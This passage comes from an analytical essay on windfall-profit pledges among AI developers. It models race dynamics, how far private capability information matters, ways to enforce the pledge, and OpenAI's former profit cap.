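A race can undo part of the gain from safety research. Gan considers what would happen if every developer had to put 25% of its computing power into safety research instead of 5%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but developers respond by putting 75% of their computing power into making their systems more capable, up from 50%. With the same safety research and a common rule on speed, the chance would be only 4%. Donations from a windfall can't pay for safety research during the race, because they arrive after it is over.

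Bova and colleagues also assume that nobody can earn a windfall without risking disaster. If a developer could earn one from an ordinary, safe product, it would have to pay without getting any extra safety. If there is an even chance that any windfall will come from such a product, the limit on donation enmity for a full pledge falls from 0.42 to 0.34 with two developers, and from 0.67 to 0.54 with five. Drafters could try to exempt windfalls from safe products, but developers would then argue that theirs was safe.

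The opposite case is worse for the pledge. A race could be dangerous even if competition kept the winner's profits below the profit trigger, and then no developer would expect to pay. The prize might also be power instead of profit. Bova and colleagues assume that the winner can give away any part of the prize, which they mention could be economic power. But a company can't easily donate its influence over governments or its lead over rivals. If half the prize took that form, even a promise to give away all profits would cover only half of it.

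### Executives who direct the donations

Larks (2023) objects in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* that the pledge would mainly benefit the people who run the company. A chief executive usually owns a small part of the firm but would gain control over a vast sum of donations. That would concentrate wealth and power and could make executives race harder.

For example, take an executive who owns 2% of a developer that earns a $2 trillion windfall. Without a pledge, the executive's share is $40 billion. With a pledge to donate half the windfall, it is $20 billion, plus the right to decide who gets the donated $1 trillion. If directing a donated dollar is worth five cents to the executive, that right is worth $50 billion and the prize rises to $70 billion. In general, the pledge increases an executive's prize if directing a donated dollar is worth more to them than their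 ownership share of that dollar, which is two cents in this example.

The race model shows how much harm this could do. Bova and colleagues assume that winners and losers value the donations equally. Suppose instead that the winner values donating half the windfall 1.5 times as highly as keeping that half, while the loser sees no difference between a rival's profits and donations chosen by that rival's executives. With a lead of 0.2, enmity of 0.5 and a pledge of half the windfall, the pledge makes the race more dangerous by lowering the leader's safety from 0.40 to 0.33.

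One answer is to take the decision away from the executives. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' proposals, the developer would pay the windfall into a trust it doesn't control. This works only if executives can't choose the trustees or later rewrite the trust's purposes. The objection still applies to a developer that promises to give money away without setting up a trust.

Shareholders could instead direct the donations in proportion to their holdings, which would remove the executives' extra power. However, shareholders who already give to charity could count their part of the windfall towards what they would have given anyway, so the pledge might change very little. It is also unclear whether the public would prefer the choices of venture capitalists to those of executives.

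Another reply is that a chief executive who expects to come second may feel safer if the winner has promised to give away half its windfall than if only the winner's shareholders and board can restrain it. This is what makes the race safer in the model, but it depends on the losers trusting whoever spends the money. The objection is therefore a strong argument for naming the causes in advance and giving all signatories an equal say in choosing the trustees, but a much weaker one against having a pledge at all.

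### How people and language models behave in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a simple version of the race online. They paired participants, each of whom ran a company, and analysed the choices of 338 people. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2.

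Unsafe choices carried a risk of losing everything, but only for a player who won or tied. The risk was highest for a winner who had always played unsafe, and this maximum was 10%, 60% or 90% in different versions. After the first round, players chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that raising the maximum from 60% to 90% would make players more careful, but it didn't. Players' attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their behaviour.

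A rival's behaviour mattered much more. After a rival had played unsafe, the odds that a player would play unsafe were about 2.4 times as high. This fits the payoffs, because if players could only be always safe or always unsafe, the best choice at a maximum risk of 60% or 90% would be to match the rival. Both being safe and both being unsafe would be equilibria, so each player needed some assurance about the other, which an assurance contract is meant to provide.

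The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Being behind was linked to more risk-taking when both players had just been safe, but only in some versions of the analysis. When a player had just been unsafe and the rival hadn't, being ahead was linked to slightly more risk-taking. Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned these analyses in advance, and they caution that the associations don't establish cause.

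The experiment also leaves out the main reason to sign a pledge, which is to reduce a risk that everyone shares. A player's recklessness endangered only that player's own winnings, so nobody gained from a rival's caution. Players also had no way to promise to share the prize. The experiment showed that people match a rival's risks, but it did not test whether they would pay to reduce a shared one.

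Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game and compared them with the human players. Over the first five rounds, humans chose unsafe development 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but the averages don't show how differently the players behaved. When the researchers sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, humans showed all eleven, while most of the models kept to a few.

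The models may not have understood the game well enough for their choices to count as strategy. When Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, so adding rivals had no consistent effect. The payoffs and prompt length also changed with the number of players, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

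A short description of the company's executive had a far larger effect. Among the models tested this way, changing the executive from the most cautious to the most daring raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Anyone who used such models to predict whether developers would sign a pledge could get very different answers by describing the executives differently.

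## How to allow for capabilities that rivals cannot see

In the race model, the follower knew exactly how far behind it was. A real developer knows a good deal about its own unreleased systems but has to guess at everyone else's. This uncertainty changes how carefully it behaves during the race and whether it will sign a pledge.

### Three states of knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues solved their model for three cases. With *no information*, developers don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. With *private information*, each developer knows only its own capability. With *public information*, everyone knows everyone's capability, as in all the race examples so far.

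To compare the cases, take the earlier race between two developers, with capabilities between 0 and 2 and enmity of 0.5. With no information, a developer that gave up one percentage point of safety would raise its chance of winning by half a point. That would gain it a quarter of a point, because winning is worth only 0.5 more than losing. But it would lose half a point, because it wins half the time and its system would then be one point more likely to fail. The loss is larger than the gain, so the developer takes every precaution.

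When each developer knows its own capability but not its rivals', a developer with capability c chooses a safety of c/(1 + e(n − 1)), up to a maximum of 1. In this example that is c/1.5, so a developer with a capability of 0.6 chooses a safety of 0.4, while one with a capability of 1.5 or more takes every precaution. Strong developers can be careful because they will probably win anyway.

| What developers know during the race | Chance of disaster, two developers | Donation enmity limit, two developers | Chance of disaster, five developers | Donation enmity limit, five developers |
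|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0.25 | 20% | 0.52 |
| Only their own | 19% | 0.39 | 44% | 0.67 |
| Everyone's | 23% | 0.42 | 45% | 0.67 |

Each limit is the highest donation enmity at which developers would accept a full pledge. We calculated the limits for developers that sign before they know anything but expect to race with the knowledge shown in the limit's row. As before, developers are more willing to sign when they expect a more dangerous race.

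Public information isn't always more dangerous than private information, though Armstrong and colleagues call this pattern "the curse of too much information". The danger comes from weak winners when information is private, and from close races, however strong the developers are, when it is public. A winner is weak only if all its rivals are weaker still. In the two-developer example, the winner's safety falls below one-half in 14% of races with private information and 23% with public. But if capabilities range only from 0 to 1, weak winners are common, and the chance of disaster is 56% with private information and 42% with public.

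Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extended the model to races in which luck also matters, so a higher score only makes winning more likely. They found that public information is safer than private information unless small leads are very likely to decide the race. In their main example, the two are equally safe when a developer whose score is 0.1 ahead wins about 65% of the time. If luck plays a larger part than that, public information is safer because developers are less tempted to cut corners in a close race. Having no information is always at least as safe as having private information.

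Hidden capabilities also make a partial pledge less effective. With two developers, public information and a donation enmity of 0.4, pledging 90% of the windfall would cut the chance of disaster from 23% to 4%. With private information, the same pledge would cut it only from 19% to 10%. A weak developer stays reckless even when it has little to gain from winning, because if it took more care it would risk losing to an even weaker one that took less. Every developer can take full precautions only if the pledge covers the whole windfall.

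### When the leader wants to leave

Bova and colleagues concluded that developers who signed a pledge before they knew anyone's capability would rarely want to back out after learning where they stood. This conclusion doesn't hold for the example they use most.

A late pledge, which developers choose once everyone's capability is public, has to satisfy the leader, because whenever the leader gains from one, the others do too. If the leader's safety without a pledge would be s, it accepts a pledged share τ when

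(2e_wc − 1)/e_wc² ≤ τ ≤ (1 − s)/e_wc.

The upper limit arises because even a pledge that removed all danger would give the leader only 1 − τe_wc, compared with s without a pledge. The lower limit matters only when donation enmity is above 0.5. At 0.6, for instance, the share has to be at least 56%, because with a smaller share the leader would lose more from the pledge than it gained from the extra safety.

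Now suppose two developers sign a full pledge early, with a donation enmity of 0.4. Under the pledge, each gets 0.6 whoever wins. Without it, a leader ahead by Δ would get Δ/0.5, which is more than 0.6 when Δ is greater than 0.3. The chance that the gap between the top two developers exceeds Δ is (1 − Δ/μ)ⁿ. From these formulas, we calculate that the leader would prefer no pledge 72% of the time with two developers and 44% of the time with five. The table divides the races by the size of the lead, with percentages rounded to whole numbers.

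| Lead | What the leader wants | Two developers | Five developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 | Prefers the full pledge to none | 28% | 56% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Prefers none, but would accept a smaller share | 16% | 21% |
| Above 0.5 | Prefers no pledge of any size | 56% | 24% |

A leader more than 0.5 ahead can already take every precaution and still win, so it would give up part of its prize by pledging and gain nothing.

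Bova and colleagues reached their more hopeful conclusion by asking whether any late pledge would be acceptable, not whether the leader would keep a pledge it had already signed. They found that an acceptable late pledge exists if donation enmity is no higher than 1/(1 + s), a limit that is always at least 0.5. They then averaged this limit over all possible leads and compared the average with the limit for an early pledge. In our example, the average is 0.59 and the early limit is 0.42.

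But that average obscures the fact that a leader 0.4 ahead would accept a pledge of up to half the windfall and still abandon a full one. It also treats every leader that is already fully safe as having a limit of 0.5, although such a leader loses from any pledge. Bova and colleagues recognised that a leader would want to weaken a strong early pledge, but they thought it would still prefer that pledge to none.

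Their claim holds better in more dangerous races. If five developers have capabilities between 0 and 1, the leader wants to leave a full pledge 17% of the time. If each developer also considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster, this falls to 1%. Drafters can therefore rely on self-interest to keep the leader in the pledge only when the race is close enough to worry it.

The early pledge is still worthwhile for both developers when they sign it, because it gives each of them 0.60 for certain instead of an expected 0.58. It works like insurance, and the leader wants to withdraw once it knows that it is ahead.

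Drafters could reduce the temptation by making the pledged share depend on the lead. For each lead, Bova and colleagues give the smallest share that makes the leader take every precaution as (1 − s)/(1 − e_wc s). This share is 71% for a lead of 0.2, 29% for a lead of 0.4, and zero for leads above 0.5. We calculate that two developers who agreed on this sliding scale in advance could each expect 0.71, compared with 0.60 under the full pledge. Neither would later prefer to have no pledge.

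However, the winner would give away only 27% of its windfall on average, so the sliding scale is much better suited to a pledge meant to make the race safer than to one meant to raise money. The scale also requires somebody to measure the lead, and leaders would want the measurement to come out high because a larger lead means a smaller donation.

### Who refuses when capabilities are private

Now suppose each developer knows only its own capability when it decides whether to sign. For simplicity, we first assume that developers learn nothing about one another from a failed pledge.

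Suppose the same two developers are considering a full pledge, with a donation enmity of 0.4. Without the pledge, a developer with capability c expects a payoff of c²/4 + 0.31, as long as c is no more than 1.5. The pledge would give it 0.6, which is more only if c is below about 1.07. A stronger developer refuses because it expects to win comfortably.

But under a unanimity rule, a developer's signature matters only if the rival signs too, and a rival that signs is probably weak. A developer with a capability of 1 would beat any rival weak enough to sign and would do so with a safety of 0.67, so it does better without the pledge. Once both developers reason this way, only those with a capability below 0.9 sign. Each has a 45% chance of being that weak, so the pledge takes effect in only 20% of races.

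This selection hurts donations more than safety. The pledge raises money only a fifth as often as one that always took effect. But races between two weak developers are the most dangerous when capabilities are private, so a pledge that covers only these races would still cut the overall chance of disaster from 19% to about 7%, though an early pledge would have removed the risk entirely. A pledge that strong developers would refuse can therefore still be worthwhile for drafters who mainly want a safer race.

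With more developers, a lower signature threshold can keep the pledge in force even if one refuses. Suppose each of five developers has a 10% chance of being secretly unwilling to sign. All five sign 59% of the time, and at least four sign 92% of the time. In the earlier example, where five signatures produced expected donations of $15.9 billion, requiring all five would raise $9.4 billion on average. Requiring only four would raise $13.5 billion if the missing signature were equally likely to be anyone's.

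However, the developer that refuses to sign may be the one that goes on to earn the windfall. If that is always the case, the four-of-five rule also raises only $9.4 billion, even though the pledge comes into force far more often. A less extreme assumption is that the front-runner is unwilling to sign half the time and each of the others a tenth of the time. At least four developers then sign 80% of the time, but in 41% of those cases the front-runner has not signed. A sponsor that judged the pledge by the number of signatories would overestimate its success, because most of the firms it bound would be unlikely to earn a windfall.

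Compensation, such as a smaller pledged share, might persuade the refusers to sign. But if capabilities are private, any developer can claim to be a reluctant front-runner. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied decisions that need everyone's consent when only each party itself knows what the decision is worth to it. They proved that the chance of agreement on a worthwhile change falls towards zero as the number of parties grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everybody knows the change is worthwhile overall.

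Their theorem applies to large groups whose members' values are independent, so it doesn't rule out agreement among five developers whose fortunes are closely linked. It does suggest that the list should be short if every signature is necessary. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of being unwilling, all of them will agree 35% of the time with ten developers and 12% with twenty.

### What a refusal tells rivals

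We have assumed that rivals learn nothing from a refusal, which Cramton and Palfrey (1990) argue in *Ratifiable Mechanisms* is implausible. When a party unexpectedly vetoes an agreement, the others will ask what kind of party would gain from doing so and change their behaviour accordingly. A party deciding whether to sign should therefore compare the agreement with what would happen once its rivals had drawn conclusions from its refusal.

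Their main example is a proposed cartel in which the firm with the lowest costs would make everything and share the revenue. Each firm knows only its own costs. A low-cost firm gains least from the agreement, so if a firm vetoes it, rivals are likely to infer that its costs are low. They then expect that firm to produce a lot, and they cut their own output to avoid a glut. This makes a veto more profitable, and it can prevent a cartel that every firm would have joined if rivals had learned nothing from a veto.

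A developer that refuses the pledge could gain in the same way. Suppose it leads by 0.2. It would get 0.4 in an open race and 0.6 under a full pledge. If its refusal convinced its rival that the lead was at least 0.5, the rival would think it couldn't win by cutting corners, and would raise its own safety from 0.2 to 0.5. The leader could then win with safety just under 0.7, so it would do better by refusing than by signing.

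Such a bluff can't work for long. Cramton and Palfrey require the inference to be consistent, meaning that the parties rivals suspect of refusing must be exactly those that would gain by refusing if rivals held that suspicion. In this example, any developer with a lead of more than 0.1 would gain by pretending that its lead was 0.5. A sensible rival would therefore infer from a refusal only that the refuser is probably ahead, and would not give up so easily.

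Refusing to sign can also hurt a developer if its rivals take the refusal as a sign of strength and respond by taking more risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how Soviet leaders exaggerated how many intercontinental missiles they had in the late 1950s, hoping that the United States would give up the race. American officials couldn't check the claim, believed they were behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. This case doesn't show how often rivals react this way, because it is one of four that Emery-Xu and colleagues chose to illustrate their model, but it should worry a developer that hopes to frighten its rivals by refusing to sign.

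A pledge may change the race even if it fails. Celik and Peters (2011), in *Equilibrium Rejection of a Mechanism*, show that proposing an agreement that some parties are bound to reject can be useful, because the rejection reveals something about them. In their example, one firm has known costs and the other has either high or low costs. The designer offers a cartel that the second firm will accept only if its costs are low. If it refuses, its rival learns that its costs are high, and the two compete with that knowledge.

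If the second firm's decision revealed nothing, the first firm would expect a profit of 0.014745 without the cartel and would reject any agreement worth less. Because the decision reveals the second firm's costs, the first firm expects only 0.014722 and will accept an agreement worth slightly less. The example proves that this effect exists, but the difference here is under 0.2%.

For a pledge, the side effect on safety could matter more. If strong developers refuse and weak ones sign, the signatures partly reveal capabilities that were private. Full disclosure would make the two-developer race slightly more dangerous but a race with capabilities between 0 and 1 safer. Signatures reveal much less, only whether a developer is above or below some level. Still, inviting developers to sign publicly could do harm even if they refuse.

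### Signing early

If developers sign before they know their own prospects, strong ones won't know to opt out, and rivals can't infer capability from a refusal. This is a better reason to sign early than the low cost of doing so, because it applies even when a windfall already looks fairly likely, as long as each developer still considers itself about as likely as the others to win.

By late 2026 that was no longer quite true. Developers knew far more about their own systems than the teams Armstrong and colleagues modelled in 2013, and some were clearly ahead. But positions could still change within months, so even a front-runner had reason to want some insurance. Its uncertainty about its position will probably shrink as a windfall gets closer, unless the technology changes direction and lets new firms catch up.

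An early signature is also weaker evidence of a developer's later conduct than rivals might hope. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two difficulties that also apply to companies. A promise that is hard to break today may become easy to break once its maker is far more powerful. The people who made it may also change their minds or be replaced.

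A company that signs a pledge in 2026 might have a different chief executive by the time it earns a windfall. The 72% calculation shows that learning the company was well ahead would be enough to make the new executive want to leave the pledge, even if they were as public-spirited as the one who signed it. An early pledge therefore depends more on enforcement than a late one, whose signatories already know what they are giving up.

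### Sealing the signatures

If developers already know their own capabilities, the organiser can at least keep the signing process from revealing them to rivals. Each developer would send its signature or refusal to a neutral agent, such as a law firm, by a fixed date. The agent would open all the replies together and announce only whether the threshold had been met. If it hadn't, the agent would destroy them.

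Nobody could then wait to see who else had signed, or refuse in order to look strong. A failed vote would still reveal something, but much less than a public refusal. Suppose again that each of five developers has a 10% chance of being unwilling, and that the pledge needs all five. If it fails, a developer that signed knows that at least one of the other four refused, so its estimate of the chance that any particular rival refused rises from 10% to 29%. With only two developers, sealing the votes would not hide a refusal, because a developer that signed a failed pledge would know that the other had refused.

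The agent could blur the result further by sometimes declaring failure at random. Suppose there are two developers, and the agent did this in 5% of the cases where both had signed. A signatory told that the pledge had failed would then put the chance that its rival had refused at 69% instead of 100%. But one in every twenty pledges that should have succeeded would be lost, which seems too many for so little secrecy.

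A harder problem is that a developer that signs wants the goodwill, so it may announce its decision before the envelopes are opened. If three of the five do so, people will wonder whether the other two signed. The rules therefore have to forbid announcements until the result is known, and should probably forbid them after a failure as well. Listed companies would need legal advice on whether they could keep such a promise secret from their shareholders.

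Sealing also ends once a pledge with a threshold below unanimity succeeds. Somebody has to know which developers it binds, and the public will want to know too, so any firm that stayed out will be identified. The firm may care less by then, since its rivals can no longer withdraw their signatures. Sealing also doesn't help persuade a strong developer to sign, because its reason for refusing is the same in private as in public.

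### Evaluating unreleased models

An outside evaluator could reduce the secrecy directly by testing systems that developers haven't released. One reason to want such testing is that, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, mutual restraint was harder to sustain when firms could hide new capabilities until deployment. A firm that abandoned restraint could build a larger lead before its rival noticed and responded. Longer delays before deployment made restraint even harder to sustain.

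However, if an evaluator publishes every developer's capabilities before the developers sign, the leader learns that it is ahead and may refuse any pledge. If the developers sign first, the evaluation can no longer affect who joins, and it can provide the measurement that a sliding scale needs. The evaluator could also report only to the pledge's trustees, who would learn the size of the lead without telling the follower whether it was close enough to overtake.

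In 2026, rivals could see one another's public models fairly well. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested such models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They estimated that the length of software task a model could complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. If a developer's internal progress kept to that pace, holding back a model for 3.6 months would hide one doubling. They also found capabilities becoming harder to measure, so even a lead in public models is uncertain.

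Outsiders could see much less of what happened inside the companies. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said it had been free to share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers. This arrangement might be enough for a pledge's trustees, who need a conclusion about the size of the lead but not the research behind it.

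Companies' published summaries can be less informative than they look. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version that METR read, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A rival that relied on the public statement wouldn't have known how close to two the estimate was.

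Extending this to every signatory would take some work, but METR had already carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. That list doesn't include xAI or any Chinese developer. Measuring a lead would also require comparable access to all the companies at about the same time, whereas assessing one company's risks requires access only to that company.

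Even with good access, an evaluator might not be able to settle how large the lead is. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to combine it. Under the sliding scale described above, the donation would be 71% of the windfall for a lead of 0.2 and 29% for a lead of 0.4. On a $2 trillion windfall, the difference is about $840 billion, so the contract would have to name who decides when the evaluator and the leader disagree.

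## How to make the pledge binding after the profits arrive

The calculations so far assume that a winner that signed the pledge will pay. But payment is due after the race, when the winner has already benefited from its rivals' caution and gains nothing more by keeping its promise. Unless it values the donations as highly as its own profit, it would rather not pay, however close the race was.

If developers foresee this, the pledge also does less for safety during the race. In the earlier race with a lead of 0.2 and a donation enmity of 0.4, pledging half the windfall raises the leader's safety from 0.40 to 0.64 if all the developers are sure the winner will pay. If they think the winner is only 50% likely to pay, it rises to just 0.48, a third of that gain.

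### Leaving early and refusing to pay

A leader often wants to leave the pledge during the race, once it learns how far ahead it is. But if the pledge then lapses, its rivals are free to take more risks to catch up, which gives a leader in a close race some reason to stay. A winner that refuses to pay after the race doesn't face this threat, because its rivals have already lost.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled penalties applied during a race. Two developers compete for a large prize over about 100 rounds. Safe development costs money and moves a developer forward one step per round. Unsafe development costs nothing and, in the main example, moves it one and a half steps, but the developer may lose everything in a disaster. Before the race, both can commit to safety, and the commitment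 counts only if both make it. If one then breaks it, its rival or an outside institution can slow it down, though a rival that does this also slows itself down. Nobody punishes a developer that never committed.

Developers in this model copy strategies that have done well in a population of 100, rather than calculating their best choice, so the results show which behaviour spreads over many races. Without commitments or penalties, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster from unsafe development. Below 33%, unsafe development spreads and gives the developers the best results as a group. Above 78%, safe development spreads. Between those figures, unsafe development spreads even though everyone would do better if everyone were safe.

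When developers could commit, development in the model was mostly unsafe at low risk and mostly safe at higher risk, which was the better result in each case. Punishing all unsafe development, whether or not the developer had committed, worked less well. It suppressed worthwhile risk-taking when punishment was effective and punishers gave up little to impose it, and it left too much unsafe development in the middle range of risk when they gave up a lot. Voluntary commitments also worked less well when punishers gave up a lot, because some developers then committed and cheated.

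These results support a pledge that binds only if others join, and that penalises developers that break it but not those that openly decline to join. The penalty in the model is a loss of speed, which can cut a cheat's progress from 1.5 steps per round to 0.5, half the pace of a safe rival. A developer that has already won no longer needs speed, so the model applies much better to promises about conduct during the race than to a promise to pay afterwards.

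O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule requires small payments before a windfall, and these could serve a similar purpose. If a signatory missed one, its rivals would learn that it was unreliable while they could still respond. The payments help only if profits reach the trigger before somebody wins.

### Whether directors may sign

After the race, the pledge depends mainly on the law. O'Keefe and colleagues focused on Delaware, where more large American companies are incorporated than in any other state. Directors there must act in the company's interests, but courts rarely second-guess their judgement of what those interests are, even when a gift's benefit to the company is intangible. The gift must also be reasonable, and Delaware courts use the limit on tax deductions for corporate donations, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. In one case they approved a settlement that included a gift to a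 museum. The parties disagreed about whether the gift was 7% of the company's net income or more than 15%, and the courts didn't decide.

Payments under the schedule would stay below 10% of pre-tax profit until that profit reached about $2.4 trillion in 2026, but a pledge of half the windfall would far exceed the guide. O'Keefe and colleagues respond that courts should judge a pledge by its expected cost on the day of signing, though they accept that this defence weakens once windfall profits are imminent. In one of the earlier estimates, Anthropic's expected cost of signing was $67 billion, which is about 4% of the company's market value after its first day of trading but nine times its annual operating profit. A court's view could therefore depend on which comparison it chose.

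The signature threshold should help directors defend a conditional pledge as an exchange and not only as a gift, because a company that signs gets its rivals' promises in return. Directors of public benefit corporations, a form that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all adopted, can also weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. But executives should not take paid jobs with the trust that receives the money. Delaware courts have found that a manager employed by a nonprofit isn't independent of its major donors, and a manager with such a conflict could lose the courts' usual deference.

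A shareholder who objects to a pledge has about three years to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a case in which shareholders sued in 1990 over a ten-year shipping contract signed in 1986. The court rejected their argument that each new payment repeated the original wrong. By the same reasoning, a shareholder could not wait until the 2030s to challenge a pledge that took effect in 2026. But with a conditional pledge, the three years may start only when enough developers have signed, because nobody has a right to the money before then.

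Even a shareholder who proved that the directors had acted wrongly might not be able to stop the payment. When shareholders challenged the sale of El Paso, an energy company, a judge thought they would probably win but refused to rewrite the merger contract because that would be unfair to the buyer. O'Keefe and colleagues expect courts to protect a trust that is owed a windfall in the same way, though they warn that judges may depart from precedent with such an unusual contract. They also looked briefly at Chinese law, which encourages companies to bear social responsibilities, but they are not experts in it, so a pledge with Chinese signatories would need its own legal analysis.

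### Who can sue the winner

A promise to make a gift is often unenforceable, but American courts make an exception for promises to charities. In California and New York, the exception applies only if somebody has acted on the promise. A conditional pledge should easily meet that requirement, since each developer signs partly because the others do.

Someone still has to sue if the winner doesn't pay. The losing developers are parties to the contract, but they may have run out of money or been bought by the winner. Members of the public usually can't sue over a charity's money. State attorneys general can, but they have little incentive to. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore make the trust itself a party to the contract and have the winner pay its legal costs. They also suggest giving an outside organisation the right to sue the trustees if they neglect their duties.

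The trust would have to act quickly to enforce the pledge. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company for abandoning its original nonprofit structure. Fortune (2026) reports that a jury rejected his claims in May because he had missed a three-year deadline, without deciding whether he was right. A time limit that protects the pledge from unhappy shareholders can therefore also block attempts to enforce it. The contract should treat every missed payment as a separate breach and let the trust inspect the winner's accounts, so that it discovers a breach in time.

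### How a winner could shrink its bill

A winner could also obey the pledge while arranging its affairs to owe very little. The table shows what a developer with $2 trillion of profit would owe under the schedule if the contract allowed each arrangement.

| How the developer reports the profit | Sum owed |
|---|---|
| All in one company and one year | $158.8 billion |
| Half in each of two years | $17.5 billion |
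| After spending $737 billion of it on expansion | $11.4 billion |
| Split equally among ten subsidiaries that the contract counts separately | $7.4 billion |

The easiest loophole to close is moving profits into subsidiaries. O'Keefe and colleagues would close it by binding the parent company and counting the profits of everything it owns. Averaging profits over several years would reduce the gain from moving them between years.

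Spending is harder to police because a developer may have good reasons to expand. Once its profits exceed 1% of world output, each extra dollar it spends costs its shareholders only 80 cents, since the other 20 cents would have gone to the trust. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest basing the pledge on the company's market value instead, because managers can't lower it without upsetting shareholders. But a company could then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

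A developer could avoid part of its pledge by underpricing its AI system in a sale to a company that never signed, if the same people own both companies. They could sell a system worth $4 trillion for $1 trillion and recover as buyers whatever they lost as sellers. The contract therefore needs an independent valuation for any sale between related companies. Some argue that selling to an unrelated company shouldn't help, because the sale price counts as profit and a seller that accepted less than the system was worth would be cheating its own shareholders. Paying the windfall out as dividends before the trust can collect would be illegal if the pledge is a binding debt, but not if it is only a statement of intent.

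### If the winner outgrows the courts

All these protections depend on the winner obeying the courts. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise that a company with a windfall would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. It could afford to fight any lawsuit, and it might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts with wide reach and a record of effective enforcement, and giving the trust access to any AI system that would help the winner in litigation. But they concede in their shorter paper that the clause probably can't solve the problem of a firm that deliberately ignores its legal commitments.

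A winning developer might be tempted to break its pledge even if a court could enforce it. If it owed $158.8 billion and thought there was an even chance that a court would make it pay, refusing would save it an expected $79.4 billion before legal costs. An additional penalty equal to the debt would remove that gain, but courts may not enforce a total so much larger than the loss. Having the trust own something valuable before the race ends would be safer.

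### Shares instead of a promise

Developers could give the trust shares now, so that it would benefit from a windfall without the winner having to hand anything over later. Every other shareholder would also want the company to protect shareholders' rights. How the company measured its profit would matter less, because profits spent well would still raise the value of the trust's shares. The trust could still lose out if the people in control diverted assets to themselves.

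Shares cost more than a promise because they also carry a claim on ordinary profits. A 7.9% stake would give the trust the same claim on a $2 trillion profit as the schedule does. At the price of Anthropic's shares after their first day of trading, that stake would be worth about $134 billion, twice the higher estimate of what signing the pledge would cost the company.

Making the race safer would take a much larger stake. In the example at the start of this section, a guaranteed transfer of a quarter of the winner's value has the same effect on safety as a promise of half the windfall that everyone gives an even chance of being kept. Even a guaranteed transfer of 7.9% would barely slow the race. Drafters may therefore have to choose between a small transfer that rivals can rely on and a large one that rivals doubt will be paid.

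As a compromise, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest bonds that turn into shares only if there is a windfall. These would cost less than ordinary shares, though the company would still have to honour the conversion. Either could be used in an assurance contract, with each developer depositing its shares or bonds with a neutral agent. The agent would pass them to the trust if enough developers did the same and return them otherwise.

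### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI has tried both a promise about future profits and a transfer of shares. It began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a company in 2019 to raise money from investors, whose returns it capped (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. The company negotiated later caps separately and expected them to be lower. Anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit, which also controlled the company. In the 2019 announcement, OpenAI warned that it might update the arrangement "as the world changes".

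Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that "binding legal commitments" capped investors' profits. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, quotes that testimony to argue against the company's plans to restructure. But according to press reports collected in *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, the cap was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, so investors limited to 100 times their investment could receive about 620 times within ten years. The open letter also cites reports that recent investors had made their money conditional on removing the cap. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* adds that investors could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion if the company didn't shed its nonprofit controls by certain deadlines.

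OpenAI abolished the cap in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders now hold ordinary shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, then worth about $130 billion, and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. It also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. If the number of shares stayed the same, the company would then be worth over $5 trillion.

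This exchange leaves the nonprofit better off unless OpenAI becomes enormously valuable. OpenAI hasn't published the total that investors and employees could have received under their caps. The table uses an assumed total of $1 trillion and leaves out the warrant.

| Eventual value of the company | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Value of a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
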